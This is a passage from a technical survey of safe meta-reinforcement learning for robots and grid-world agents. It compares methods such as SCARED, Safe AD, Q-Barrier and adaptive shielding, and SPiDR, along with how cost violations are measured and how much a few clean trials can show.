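$$\pi \leftarrow \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k R_k\Big] - \lambda \sum_k \big[\mathbb{E}[C_k] - d\big]_+, \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \Big[\lambda + \eta\,\max_k\big(\mathbb{E}[C_k] - d\big)\Big]_+ .$$

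The worst episode determines the change in the multiplier. In the example it exceeds the budget by 2, so $\lambda$ rises by $2\eta$ even though the average cost is only 8.

Moeini and colleagues implement the updates with one critic for reward and another for cost. The training loss adds the cost penalty to every step of any recorded episode that went over budget. This is stricter than the formula. If a policy's first episode has a cost of 0 or 16 with equal probability, its expected cost is 8 and the formula applies no penalty, but the implementation penalizes the episodes with a cost of 16.

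### What the theorem guarantees

A *fixed point* is a policy-multiplier pair that neither update changes. Moeini and colleagues prove that the policy in every fixed point is feasible in every episode and earns the highest reward that the limits allow. Conversely, every such policy forms a fixed point with a multiplier at least as large as the largest of the $K$ optimal multipliers in the standard approach.

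The multiplier $\lambda$ only needs to be large enough. Suppose an agent can gain at most 3 units of reward for each unit it overspends. With $\lambda = 2$, going over budget may still increase its reward after the penalty. With $\lambda = 4$ it cannot, and $\lambda = 40$ gives the same best policy, because a policy that stays within budget incurs no penalty. Optimization textbooks call this an *exact penalty*. An ordinary penalty on the whole cost, rather than only on the overspending, lacks this property.

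The proof assumes that expected rewards and costs are bounded and vary continuously with the policy, and that an optimal feasible policy exists. It also assumes a zero duality gap, so the Lagrangian problem has the same optimal value as the original. The statement covers every multiplier above the threshold, but the proof covers only the threshold itself. If the best policy stays strictly below the budget in every episode, the second update keeps lowering any positive multiplier, so the only fixed point has $\lambda = 0$. This does not affect the main conclusion.

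Moeini and colleagues do not prove that training reaches a fixed point, though in their grid-world experiment it was more stable than with the naive Lagrangian method. Their theorem describes the solution of the optimization problem, so it does not guarantee that a trained network will stay within budget on tasks unlike those it trained on.

### Hazards near the centre, then near the edge

In SafeDarkRoom, an agent starts at the centre of a 9×9 grid with obstacles (for example, 25) and observes only its own position. Reaching the hidden goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and each step onto an obstacle costs 1. SafeDarkMujoco has the same structure in continuous space, where the agent is a simulated point-shaped or car-like robot with no range sensor. In both environments, the agent can discover an obstacle only by touching it.

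Earlier benchmarks of this type held out some goal positions at random, so most test goals lay between training goals and an agent could interpolate. Moeini and colleagues instead make goals and obstacles more likely to be near the centre in training and near the edge in testing. The probability of a position at distance $\rho$ from the centre is proportional to $e^{-\rho/2}$ in training and $e^{\rho/2}$ in testing. On the 9×9 grid, a corner is about 6% as likely as the centre in training and about 17 times as likely in testing, so layouts near the edge are rare in training but still possible.

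The third benchmark, SafeVelocity, is easier. Simulated HalfCheetah and Ant robots run under a speed setting that varies by task, and the test settings come from the same range as the training settings.

### How return, cost and budget move together

On all five robots and grids, SCARED's return rose and its cost fell as the history grew, and it outperformed every baseline that Moeini and colleagues tried. Higher budgets led to higher total returns. The highest cost in any episode followed the budget closely, and nearly all episodes stayed within it.

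*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) reran SCARED on 100 test tasks per environment and found that it can be too cautious. In SafeDarkRoom, with budgets between 1 and 15, it reached the goal in about 62% of episodes at an average cost of 1.66. With a budget near 1, it reached the goal in fewer than one episode in five (its total return over 50 episodes stayed below 10), so much of its safety at small budgets came from giving up on the goal.

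Two gradient-based baselines updated their weights after each episode. MAML with a cost penalty did not become both safe and successful in any environment. The Xu–Zhu method earned higher returns than MAML on the speed tasks but did not reduce its violations. Neither baseline changed its behaviour with the budget. Moeini and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a history across episodes, although the baselines also differ from SCARED in their networks and training.

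### Imitating a safe learner

*Algorithm distillation* is another way to train an in-context agent. The designer runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and records its learning process, from unskilled early episodes to skilled late ones. A transformer then learns to predict each next action from the preceding history. If training succeeds, the transformer imitates the algorithm's improvement as well as its final skill. The safe version, Safe AD, uses recordings of a Lagrangian algorithm and gives the transformer two targets, a desired return and a cost budget. The user must choose both at test time, and some combinations, such as a high return at zero cost, may be impossible.

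Safe AD learned more slowly than SCARED in SafeDarkRoom, despite using about four times as many environment steps and a network four times as large. On the navigation tasks its return improved but its cost did not fall, and on Ant its cost rose while its return fell. It also responded inconsistently to the budget.

The recorded data may explain part of this failure. In November 2026, Kwon and colleagues replaced the recordings with those of their budget-aware teacher, which searches for the hidden task and then switches to expert behaviour. In the grid world, the teacher tries an unexplored move with probability

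$$0.1 + 0.9\,\frac{\text{remaining budget}}{15},$$

and otherwise waits, except that it must move after two waits in a row. With the full budget of 15 it always explores, and with 5 left it does so 40% of the time. It never repeats a move that incurred a cost. Once it finds the goal, it takes the shortest path that it knows to be free of obstacles.

Safe AD trained on these recordings reached the goal in 49% of its final episodes with the car, while the earlier version had stayed near 5%. On HalfCheetah and Ant, its return became positive. The two versions were trained on different numbers of tasks and tested differently, so the teacher may not account for all of the improvement. Recording the teacher under varied budgets instead of one fixed budget raised return and lowered cost in the grid world and on HalfCheetah, but on the other robots cost rose in some cases and fell in others. The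 approach also requires a new search rule and a new expert for each type of environment, which removes some of the appeal of learning from data.

The penalty that Kwon and colleagues add after an episode over budget is called A-Lag. A second output $\hat c(a)$ of the frozen network predicts the immediate cost of each action, and the agent chooses actions with probability

$$\pi_\lambda(a) \propto \pi_\theta(a)\,e^{-\lambda \hat c(a)} .$$

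After each episode, $\lambda$ rises or falls in proportion to how far the cost was above or below the budget. In the grid world, costs of 12, 8 and 4 under a budget of 10 raise $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.13 and then return it to 0, because the shortfall in the second episode cancels the excess in the first. For a fixed history, raising $\lambda$ never increases the expected predicted cost of the next action. This does not guarantee a lower total cost, because new actions lead to new states and the prediction covers only the next step.

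A-Lag reduced the average cost in all five environments and lowered the final return in four. With the car, the average cost fell from 14.8 to 11.8 and the success rate from 49% to 46%. Across the environments, 14% to 18% of episodes still went over budget. The result depends on the training data. In a further study with less data and various mixtures of strong and weak experts, A-Lag had the lower average cost in only 16 of 25 comparisons.

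### Why a falling cost is weaker than anytime safety

Falling cost curves are good evidence that an agent is learning, but they don't show that it was safe while it learned. If the budget is 10, episode costs of 12, 8 and 4 exceed it in the first episode despite falling steadily, while rising costs of 7, 8 and 9 stay within it. SCARED is trained with an objective close to anytime safety, which means staying within budget in every episode, but nothing enforces this on a new task after training.

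The early episodes are the hardest to keep safe because the agent learns where the obstacles are by hitting them. In the A-Lag experiments, violations became less frequent and less severe after the first episode in every environment.

A large enough budget can allow for this learning. In SafeDarkRoom, the agent could keep every episode within a whole-number budget if, once the budget was used up, it moved only between cells it knew to be cost-free. A fast robot can't apply this rule as easily because it may keep incurring costs while it slows down.

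### Checking each action against the remaining budget

The Q-Barrier shield of Kwon and colleagues is a learned, softer version of such a rule for SCARED. Four critics predict the cost of the rest of the episode after each candidate action, and the shield uses the highest prediction, $\hat Q^+(a)$. If $B$ is the remaining budget, each action that the policy might take gets the weight

$$w(a) = \pi_\theta(a \mid s, H)\,\exp\!\big(-[\hat Q^+(a) - B]_+\big).$$

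Actions with predicted costs of at most $B$ keep their weight. The implementation sets $B$ to 1.25 or 1.5 times the remaining budget, depending on the environment, so the shield allows some predicted overspending. Suppose 4 units of budget remain, the factor is 1.25, and two equally likely actions have predicted costs of 3 and 7 in the critics' units. The second exceeds the threshold of 5 by 2, so its probability falls from 50% to about 12%. For continuous actions, the shield reweights eight actions sampled from the policy.

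| Environment | Return, SCARED | Return, with shield | Cost, SCARED | Cost, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Ant | 248 | 324 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah | 253 | 154 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

On the first two, the shield improved both return and safety. On HalfCheetah, where its model of the dynamics was least accurate, it reduced return by 39%. With the point robot and the car, the shield at first led to higher costs than SCARED alone, at the stage where anytime safety is hardest to achieve. Its costs were lower only from the third episode on for the point robot and from the second for the car.

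Kwon and colleagues limit only the average cost over all episodes, so episodes costing 12, 8 and 4 would satisfy a budget of 8. Their method failed to meet even this weaker limit when the budget was close to zero. They prove that one step reduces the gap between the remaining budget and the predicted cost by no more than the errors of the critics and the dynamics model. This does not guarantee that a whole episode stays within budget, because the errors add up and the shield can still pick an action whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget. It did so in 26% of decisions on HalfCheetah and in less than 5% elsewhere.

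### When the history outgrows the training

When an agent adapts by reading its history, its cost also depends on the length of the histories it was trained on. Kwon and colleagues trained one version of the shielded agent on histories of 300 steps, or about ten episodes, and another on 1,500 steps, then ran both for 50 episodes in SafeDarkRoom. At episode 10, the short-history agent had a cost of 1.1, compared with 2.4 for the long-history agent. By episode 50, the short-history agent's cost had risen to 4.7, while the long-history agent's had fallen to 0.6.

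Limiting the input to the length used in training did not solve the problem. The agents for the point robot and the car had trained on about 20 episodes at a time. The researchers ran them for 100 episodes and always supplied only the latest 1,500 steps:

| Robot | Success at episode 20 | Success at episode 100 | Cost at episode 20 | Cost at episode 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 64% | 34% | 1.7 | 11.5 |
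| Car | 91% | 5% | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The task never changed during these runs, so the agents lost skills they had already shown on it. Clearing the history every 20 episodes might restore the earlier behaviour, but the robot would then have to find the hazards again by touching them.

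## How far from the training tasks does safety hold?

The agents that lost their skills over long histories were still on an unchanged task, but after deployment the task can differ from every training task. Whether the agent then stays within its budget depends on how the task differs, and published tests cover some kinds of difference much better than others.

### Five ways a new task can differ

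The smallest difference between a new task and the training tasks is an unseen value inside the training range. Moeini and colleagues compare this to training with goals on the black squares of a chessboard and testing on the white ones. The agent can succeed by interpolating from what it learned on the surrounding squares. Their own speed tasks are of this kind. A value beyond the range requires extrapolation. A new task can also have new dynamics, because a property that was constant in training changes or because the simulator left out some effect. It can also contain a new kind of hazard or have a different cost budget.

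Two papers focus on changes in dynamics. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) filters actions with a model that adjusts to the new task. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses simulation to train a policy that should be safe on a real robot without adapting.

| Difference from training | Example for a running robot | Tests that include it |
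|---|---|---|
| Unseen value inside the range | Speed limit of 1.2 after training on 1.0 to 1.5 | Li and colleagues; Ni and Kamgarpour; Moeini and colleagues |
| Value beyond the range | Speed limit of 0.5 after the same training | Cho and Sun; Wang and colleagues; Kwon and colleagues |
| New dynamics | Slippery floor after training with constant friction | Luo and colleagues; As and colleagues |
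| New kind of hazard | Low beam after training on open ground | Shithil and Liu, in part |
| Different budget | 5 unsafe steps allowed instead of 10 | Cho and Sun; Moeini and colleagues, inside the trained range |

Some tests fall between rows of the table. SCARED's edge-of-map layouts can appear in training but rarely do, and MESA's robot trained with dead joints and was then tested with weakened ones, a fault new to it. Cho and Sun changed the layout, the number of hazards and the budget all at once, so their results do not show which change was hardest.

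New kinds of hazard have had the least testing. Kwon and colleagues add more obstacles at test time, but of a familiar kind, and Grbic and Risi assume that hazards look the same on every task. Shithil and Liu come closest to testing new hazards, using a robot arm whose critic missed many unsafe runs when the scene contained unfamiliar objects.

### How far does a worst-case guarantee reach?

Ni and Kamgarpour bound how much a policy's safety margin can change between two tasks. They do not work out how far from a training task a policy stays safe, but the distance follows directly from their bound. If the policy has a margin of $\xi$ on the training task, and the margin falls by at most $L$ times the distance to the new task, the policy is certain to be feasible when

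$$\text{distance} \le \frac{\xi}{L}, \qquad L = \frac{1+\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, $L$ is 190, so a margin of 1 covers a distance of about 0.005. Suppose the tasks differ only in how often a robot slips, and it trained on a floor where it slips 10% of the time. The guarantee then holds on floors where it slips up to about 10.5% of the time. The largest possible margin, 10, covers a distance of only 0.053. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $L$ is 19,900, and a margin of 1 covers a distance of 0.00005.

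A policy may still be safe far beyond this distance. The bound assumes that the dynamics change in the most harmful way at every state, and that a single wrong step can ruin the rest of the run. Real changes are usually less harmful. For example, a wheeled robot that stays safe by standing still keeps its full safety margin on any level floor, however slippery. The calculation therefore limits what the theorem can guarantee, but measuring how well a particular policy transfers requires experiments.

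For many simulated robots, the bound gives no information. The distance includes the total variation between next-state distributions, and in a deterministic simulator this is 1 whenever the next states differ, even by a micrometre. By this measure, a robot that is one gram heavier can be as far away as one that weighs twice as much. A useful guarantee for such robots needs a distance that reflects how far apart the next states are, like the one As and colleagues use.

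### How the safeguards fail on unfamiliar tasks

An agent can't identify a task that is missing from its prior, so it can become confident in the wrong one. Suppose the delivery robot starts out 90% sure that it is in building A, but it is actually in building C, which is missing from its prior and has an icy ramp. In C, its wheels slip on the test patch with probability 0.35, compared with 0.1 in A and 0.8 in B. The robot slips on 7 of 20 crossings. By Bayes' rule, A is now about 1,300 times as likely as B, so the robot is 99.9% sure that the ramp is dry, and it falls. More crossings would usually make it even more certain, because the update depends only on how well A fits the data relative to B, even if neither fits well.

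Learned encoders can make the same mistake, even though they have no explicit list of tasks. Moeini and colleagues write that most meta-reinforcement learning without weight updates works by matching a new task to a similar training task and acting as if the two were the same. If no training task was similar, the agent still acts on the closest match.

A confidence set fails when the model cannot represent the new dynamics. In the earlier example of a robot near a wall, the model assumed a steady drift, and 40 observations narrowed its estimate to $0.2 \pm 0.05$. Suppose the drift is really 0.2 where the robot collected its data but 0.6 close to the wall. The filter allows for a drift of at most 0.25, so the robot can reach the wall while moving at 0.35. Five new readings of 0.6 would raise the estimate only to about 0.24 and would not widen the set, because its width depends on the amount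 of data, not on how well the model predicted it.

A safety module can block only the dangers it recognizes. A critic trained on solid walls may give a glass door a risk close to zero, and the filter then lets the robot drive into it. Switching to a recovery policy when the critic is uncertain, as Shithil and Liu's robot does, helps if the door produces unusual sensor readings, but not if the readings look like those of an open doorway.

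### Adaptive shielding: a margin that grows with the errors

The shield of Kwon and colleagues sets its safety margin from the model's recent prediction errors, so the margin grows when predictions get worse. The model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of outputs from several networks:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_i b_i\, g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

The networks $g_i$ learn from 1,000 recorded episodes and then stay fixed. On a new task, the agent fits only the weights $b_i$ to its latest transitions, using a small least-squares calculation. The policy also receives these weights as input, so it can adapt along with the shield.

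When the robot is close to a hazard, the shield takes the following steps:

1. The policy proposes several actions.
2. The model predicts the robot's next distance from the nearest obstacle for each one.
3. The shield keeps an action only if this distance is greater than $d + 2\Gamma$, where $d$ is the required distance and $\Gamma$ is a bound on the prediction error. The bound counts twice because the positions of both the robot and the obstacle are predictions.
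4. The agent picks one of the safest remaining actions at random. If none remain, it takes the proposed action with the highest safety score.

The bound $\Gamma$ comes from conformal prediction. With 100 recorded errors and a permitted failure rate of 2%, the basic version of the method uses the second-largest error. If the required distance is 0.2 metres and $\Gamma$ is 0.03, an action must keep the robot 0.26 metres away. If the floor becomes slippery and $\Gamma$ rises to 0.1, the robot must stay 0.4 metres away.

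Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

$$\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted failure rate of the error bound and $\bar\epsilon$ is the average probability that no action passes the check. At $\delta = 2\%$, the bound is 20 unsafe steps in 1,000 if a safe action is always available. If no action passes on 5% of steps, the bound rises to 69.

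The proof assumes that the prediction error is within $\Gamma$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ at every step. Adaptive conformal prediction controls only the long-run share of errors that exceed the bound, so these errors could cluster where the robot makes sharp turns near obstacles. The agent also spends the first 100 steps of each episode collecting prediction errors without the conformal margin, so its protection is weakest when it has the least data about the task. The proof further requires the robot's state to include the positions of nearby obstacles, so it does not cover hazards that the sensors cannot detect.

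The experiments used two simulated robots, a point and a car, on four Safety Gym tasks. In training, gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction each took values from 0.3 to 1.7. In the out-of-distribution tests, they ranged from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5, and there were more obstacles. Each method had three training runs, with 100 test episodes per trained policy. The full method, which also discourages risky actions during training, earned high reward with a low violation rate on all four tasks. The baselines CPO and Saute also had few violations but earned less reward. These baselines received the true values of the hidden parameters, while the shielded agent had to infer the dynamics.

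Results were more mixed in a separate comparison that varied the number of proposed actions. With ten proposals per step, the full method had between 0.65% and 2.3% unsafe steps. This was lower than the rate of the unshielded underlying algorithm on four of the eight robot-task combinations and higher on the other four. Kwon and colleagues explain that when the model's errors are large, the safety scores can favour the wrong action. A model that predicts poorly on an unfamiliar task therefore weakens the shield even if the conformal margin widens.

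### SPiDR: safety without adaptation

As and colleagues start from domain randomization, which trains a single policy on many random versions of a simulator. The safe form limits the average cost across these versions, but a small error shared by all of them can break the limit in the real world. In their three-state example, an action can lead to a state that costs 1 at every later step. If the probability of this is 0.51 in every simulator and 0.52 in reality, then at $\gamma = 0.9$ the action has an expected cost of $9 \times 0.51 = 4.59$ in simulation and $9 \times 0.52 = 4.68$ in reality. With a limit of exactly 4.59, training allows the action, and the real robot exceeds the limit.

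The simulated and real tasks are only 0.01 apart, but a policy with no margin below the cost limit will exceed it if the cost rises at all. The worst-case bound can also be cautious. A factor of 190 would allow for a rise of 1.9 here, but the cost rises by only 0.09.

SPiDR creates a margin by adding a penalty where the outcome of an action is uncertain. At each training step, the algorithm runs the same action from the same state in several simulators with different parameters. It adds up the variances of the predicted next-state components to get $v(s,a)$, then trains the policy on the cost

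$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\,v(s,a).$$

Suppose four simulators predict that a car will move to 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 metres, and agree on everything else. The variance is 0.005, so at $\lambda = 45$ the action has an extra cost of 0.225 even if no simulator predicts a violation. The policy learns to avoid such actions unless their reward justifies using part of the budget.

The safety theorem relies on the following bound for any policy:

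$$\text{real cost} \;\le\; \text{average simulated cost} + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[D_W].$$

Here $D_W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, and $L_C$ is the fastest rate at which the expected future cost can change with the state. If the penalty is at least as large as the worst possible gap at every state and action, a policy that meets its budget in simulation also meets it in reality.

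These conditions are hard to satisfy exactly. If a cost jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, as it does in one of the robot experiments, the expected future cost generally jumps too, so $L_C$ is not finite. The real gap is also unknown, so SPiDR uses $v$ in its place. As and colleagues justify this by assuming that the real dynamics are close to the mixture of simulated ones. If every simulator leaves out the same effect, their predictions can agree and still be wrong, and the penalty will be too small.

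To test this weakness in simulation, As and colleagues changed properties that had been constant in training, such as body density, friction and pole length, for a walking robot, a pole on a cart and other systems. They also trained a race car without tyre forces and then tested it with them. SPiDR met the cost limits on all six tasks, whereas ordinary domain randomization exceeded them on all six. On the race car, SPiDR was the only method that met the limit. Domain randomization remained unsafe there even when the researchers widened the training range for the throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

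They also tested the policies on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1, with five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1. The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The Go1 had to follow velocity commands, and it incurred a cost of 1 at each step when any joint was in the outer quarter of its range. SPiDR met the cost limit on both robots. Domain randomization greatly exceeded both limits, although its policies had met them in simulation. SPiDR also earned more reward on the car, because the faster policies from domain randomization often overshot the goal. On the Go1, SPiDR completed every trial without falling. RAMU, a robust method trained on one version of the simulator, followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest.

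As and colleagues also used the real robots to set the penalty $\lambda$. They recommend starting with a large value and lowering it on the real system until the cost is close to the budget. The first run is safe only if the initial value is large enough, which the designer has to judge from knowledge of the simulator. Setting a stricter budget in simulation is simpler, but it failed on the race car. Even with a training budget of zero, the real car exceeded its cost limit, because the training algorithm could not find a policy that met that budget.

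SPiDR's policy cannot become less cautious when a task turns out to be easy, but it could serve as a safe starting point for a method that adapts. Ni and Kamgarpour list SPiDR among the ways to find the safe policy their algorithm needs, and As et al. propose combining SPiDR with safe exploration on the real system.

### Recognizing an unfamiliar task and falling back

An agent can detect many unfamiliar tasks by checking how well its best explanation fits the data. In building A, the delivery robot would slip seven or more times in 20 crossings only about 0.24% of the time. In building B, it would slip seven times or fewer about 0.0015% of the time. A robot that tested both explanations would reject both and could take the long route, even though it considered A much more likely than B.

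Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm has a similar check, which discards a policy when the measured rewards or costs do not match the predictions. If it discards the whole library, the new task is probably unlike all the representative tasks. The published algorithm does not specify what to do in this case. It could keep running the safe policy, but the evidence that this policy is safe comes from the same representative tasks.

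Detection must also come early enough for the fallback to work. The robot in the earlier braking example travels at 2 metres per second and can just stop on a wet floor if it brakes 2 metres from the wall. On an oily floor where it can brake at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 4 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 1.4 metres per second. If it had slowed to 1 metre per second when the floor first seemed unfamiliar, it would have needed only 1 metre. A fallback is therefore safer if it leaves room for dynamics worse than any in training, and if the agent starts it before knowing exactly what has changed.

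Some methods offer a stronger guarantee about when to switch to a safe policy than about what happens after the switch. The filter in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* switches to a learned safe policy when the range of possible safety values suggests danger. Its guarantee limits how often, over the long run, the filter's uncertainty estimates for the original policy are wrong. It does not ensure that the learned safe policy will work under new dynamics, so the paper calls the guarantee soft rather than hard.

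*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes a stricter design. A shield checks every proposed action against a model with unknown parameters, such as braking strength, and replaces any action that fails the check with one from a fallback policy. As the agent collects data, the shield estimates the parameters more precisely. Each estimate uses up part of a total permitted probability of failure, typically a small value such as $10^{-6}$, and the shield skips an estimate if too little remains. The agent may influence which measurements the shield uses, but its choice cannot depend on their values, so it cannot select only the favourable ones.

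The monitor and the fallback policy use the same estimates, so one wrong assumption about the sensors or the form of the model can make both fail. A fallback that depends on fewer assumptions, such as a low speed limit that applies until the robot has measured its brakes, can still protect the robot when the model is wrong.

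## How are violations measured, and do the published results agree?

Papers on safe meta-reinforcement learning measure violations in at least five ways, so two groups can test the same method and disagree about whether it is safe without either making a mistake.

### Five measures of the same costs

Suppose two agents each adapt to two tasks over three episodes, with a cost budget of 10 per episode. A step inside a hazard costs more the deeper the agent is. Agent A goes straight through hazards, and each of its unsafe steps costs 2. Agent B moves along their edges, and each of its unsafe steps costs 0.5. The table gives each episode's cost, with the number of unsafe steps in brackets.

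| Agent | Task | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 12 (6) | 12 (6) | 10 (5) |
| A | 2 | 12 (6) | 10 (5) | 10 (5) |
| B | 1 | 4 (8) | 4 (8) | 2 (4) |
| B | 2 | 22 (44) | 8 (16) | 2 (4) |

Agent B is safer by two of the measures and Agent A by the other three:

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean episode cost | 11 | 7 | B |
| Highest cost over test tasks, last episode | 10 | 2 | B |
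| Highest cost over episodes | 12 | 22 | A |
| Mean unsafe time steps per episode | 5.5 | 14 | A |
| Total cost above budget during adaptation | 6 | 12 | A |

The mean episode cost is the measure closest to what a CMDP limits, provided the average covers one policy on one task. If it also covers several tasks and episodes, low costs can offset high ones. The task-averaged violation of Khattar and colleagues has the same problem. Moeini and colleagues partly avoid it by plotting a separate mean for each episode number. Their plot would show 12, 11 and 10 for Agent A and 13, 6 and 2 for Agent B, which reveals the poor start but not that it happened on only one task.

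Xu and Zhu plot the highest cost on any test task after each adaptation step. In the example, this measure favours Agent A in the first episode (12 against 22) and Agent B in the last. One hard task can determine the result, and the highest cost tends to rise as researchers add test tasks.

Limiting the highest cost over episodes is stricter than a CMDP limit, which applies to expected cost. Suppose a feasible policy has an expected cost of 8 under a budget of 10, and its episode costs follow a Poisson distribution, a common model for random counts. About 18% of its episodes then cost more than 10, so 20 episodes have a 98% chance of including at least one that exceeds the budget. Moeini and colleagues average the highest cost over tasks, which would reduce Agent B's 22 to 13.

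Li and colleagues count unsafe time steps. This suits a state-wise constraint, but it ignores how serious each violation is. The count equals the total cost only in environments where every unsafe step has a cost of 1. According to *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), the Safety Gymnasium benchmark assigns a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit and 1 for touching a wall in its circle tasks. In its goal tasks, the cost is proportional to how deeply the robot enters a hazard.

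Total violations during adaptation are the closest measure of the harm a real robot would do while learning. Luo and colleagues report a total of this kind. Longer tests leave more time for violations, so totals are comparable only between tests of equal length.

Discounting also affects all of these figures. Researchers may discount the cost during training but not when they report it. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a fast simulated benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, defines the limit on the discounted cost but compares the undiscounted cost of each episode with a threshold of 25. In an episode of 1,000 steps, 25 unsafe steps have a discounted cost of about 2.5 at $\gamma = 0.99$ if they are evenly spaced, and about 22 if they all come at the start.

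Researchers may also divide each cost by its limit, as *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) does. This allows averaging over tasks whose costs have different scales, which *SB-TRPO* (2025) notes is common in that benchmark. The ratio becomes misleading when a budget is close to zero. One unsafe step under a budget of 0.1 gives a ratio of 10. If nine other tasks each have a ratio of 0.5, the average is 1.45, which suggests a general violation even though only one task exceeded its limit.

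### Meta-training progress or adaptation steps

Many papers plot cost against meta-training progress. Each point comes from testing the agent at that stage of training, and a falling curve shows that further meta-training makes the agent safer on new tasks. The curve does not show how the cost changes within a test, from the agent's first episode on a new task to its last. If researchers tested Agent B only after it had adapted, they would record a cost of 2 on both tasks and miss the episode with a cost of 22.

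Li and colleagues plot violations only against meta-training progress. At test time, the agent first gathers experience on the new task and can then draw a fresh latent vector for the evaluation. They do not specify whether the published counts include violations that occur while the agent gathers this experience.

Xu and Zhu publish meta-training and adaptation plots for two environments, Half-Cheetah and Point-Circle. The meta-training plots, which cover 300 iterations on Half-Cheetah and 500 on Point-Circle, show the cost after one adaptation step, so they leave out the meta-policy itself, the first policy a robot would run on a new task. The adaptation plots include it because they run from step 0 to step 15. On Half-Cheetah, a violation of one unit is easy to see only in the adaptation plot, where the vertical axis covers 9.5 to 12.5. The axis in the training plot reaches about 80.

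Adaptation plots describe one finished meta-policy, so they do not show whether a slightly shorter or longer training run would have been as safe. They also do not show how many episodes each adaptation step takes. If an agent runs each policy for 20 episodes to estimate its costs, 16 policies take 320 episodes, and a policy that is one unit over budget per episode adds 20 units of excess cost. A plot against the number of environment steps would reflect all of these episodes.

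### How much can a few clean trials show?

Suppose an agent has the same probability $p$ of a violation in every episode, and the episodes are independent. It gets through $n$ episodes without a violation with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$. The approximation is good from about 30 episodes on.

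| Trials, all without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

AL-Sunni and colleagues' quadrotor passed the fan safely in all eight flights, which is compatible with a collision rate of up to 31%. As and colleagues' four-legged robot completed ten trials without a fall, so its true fall rate could be as high as 26%. These trials are still useful for comparison because other methods failed in most of theirs. A single violation in $n$ trials raises the upper bound on the violation rate to about $4.7/n$.

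The rule applies only to whatever researchers sampled independently. A thousand clean episodes on one task are weak evidence about other tasks, because every episode shares the same physics and hazards. If an agent is safe in 100 episodes on each of ten tasks, the bound on the share of unsafe tasks is still 26%. The same applies to training runs with different random seeds. Even after three safe runs, more than half of all runs could still produce an unsafe agent.

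Averages can hide a violation even when a test is repeated several times. Ni and Kamgarpour tested each method in ten runs, with one randomly drawn task per run, and plotted the average cost across runs against a limit of 1.5. Nine runs with a cost of 1.3 and one with a cost of 3 would average 1.47, which is within the limit. They report that every method explored safely, but the averaged curve doesn't show whether each run stayed within the limit.

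### The common test environments

Most experiments use a simulated running robot with a speed limit, a navigation task from Safety Gymnasium or its predecessor Safety Gym, or a small grid world.

| Environment | Study | Tasks | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, fixed speed limit | Li and colleagues | 100 for training, 30 for testing | 3 training runs |
| HalfCheetah and Ant, varying speed setting | Moeini and colleagues | Settings from 0.5 to 1.0 in steps of 0.05, some held out | 100 budgets, 20 episodes each |
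| Circle and button navigation | Cho and Sun | 5 drawn in each round of meta-training | 3 training runs |
| Point and car robots, hidden obstacles | Moeini and colleagues | Random layouts | 100 budgets, 20 episodes each |
| 9×9 grid, hidden obstacles | Moeini and colleagues | Random layouts | 100 budgets, 50 episodes each |
| 7×7 grid, varying noise | Ni and Kamgarpour | 10 for testing | 10 runs, one task each |
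| 4×4 Frozen Lake | Khattar and colleagues | 10 | 10 runs |

Papers use the same environments but define different tasks in them. *Safety-Gymnasium* evaluates single agents on 40 fixed navigation tasks and 6 fixed speed tasks. To turn one of these into a family of tasks, each research group chooses which properties vary and over what range. For example, the code for Cho and Sun's method, *meta cpo*, includes modified versions of the button and circle tasks. A cost of 8 on Point-Circle in one paper is therefore not comparable with the same cost on Point-Circle in another.

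No shared benchmark fills this gap. Tomilin and colleagues list about twenty widely used reinforcement learning benchmarks, and the only one they label as meta-reinforcement learning, XLand-MiniGrid, has no safety component. Their benchmark has eight kinds of task at three levels of difficulty but does not test meta-learning. None of the seven safe algorithms they tried was best on every task, which is a reason to be careful with results from only one or two environments.

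They also measured how many training runs a comparison needs. Confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five runs and slowly after that, so they used ten. Standard statistics give the same pattern. If costs have a standard deviation of 2 across training runs, a 95% interval for the mean is about ±5.0 with three runs, ±2.5 with five and ±1.4 with ten. With three runs and a budget of 10, an observed mean of 8 does not establish that the method stays within budget on average.

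### Four accounts of the Xu–Zhu method

Three other groups have tried Xu and Zhu's method. Moeini and colleagues call it SafeMeta, and Ni and Kamgarpour call it Safe Meta-RL.

| Study | Environments | Starting policy | Test tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Zhu | Six simulated robot environments | Meta-policy from training | Unseen tasks | Strict compliance with the limits |
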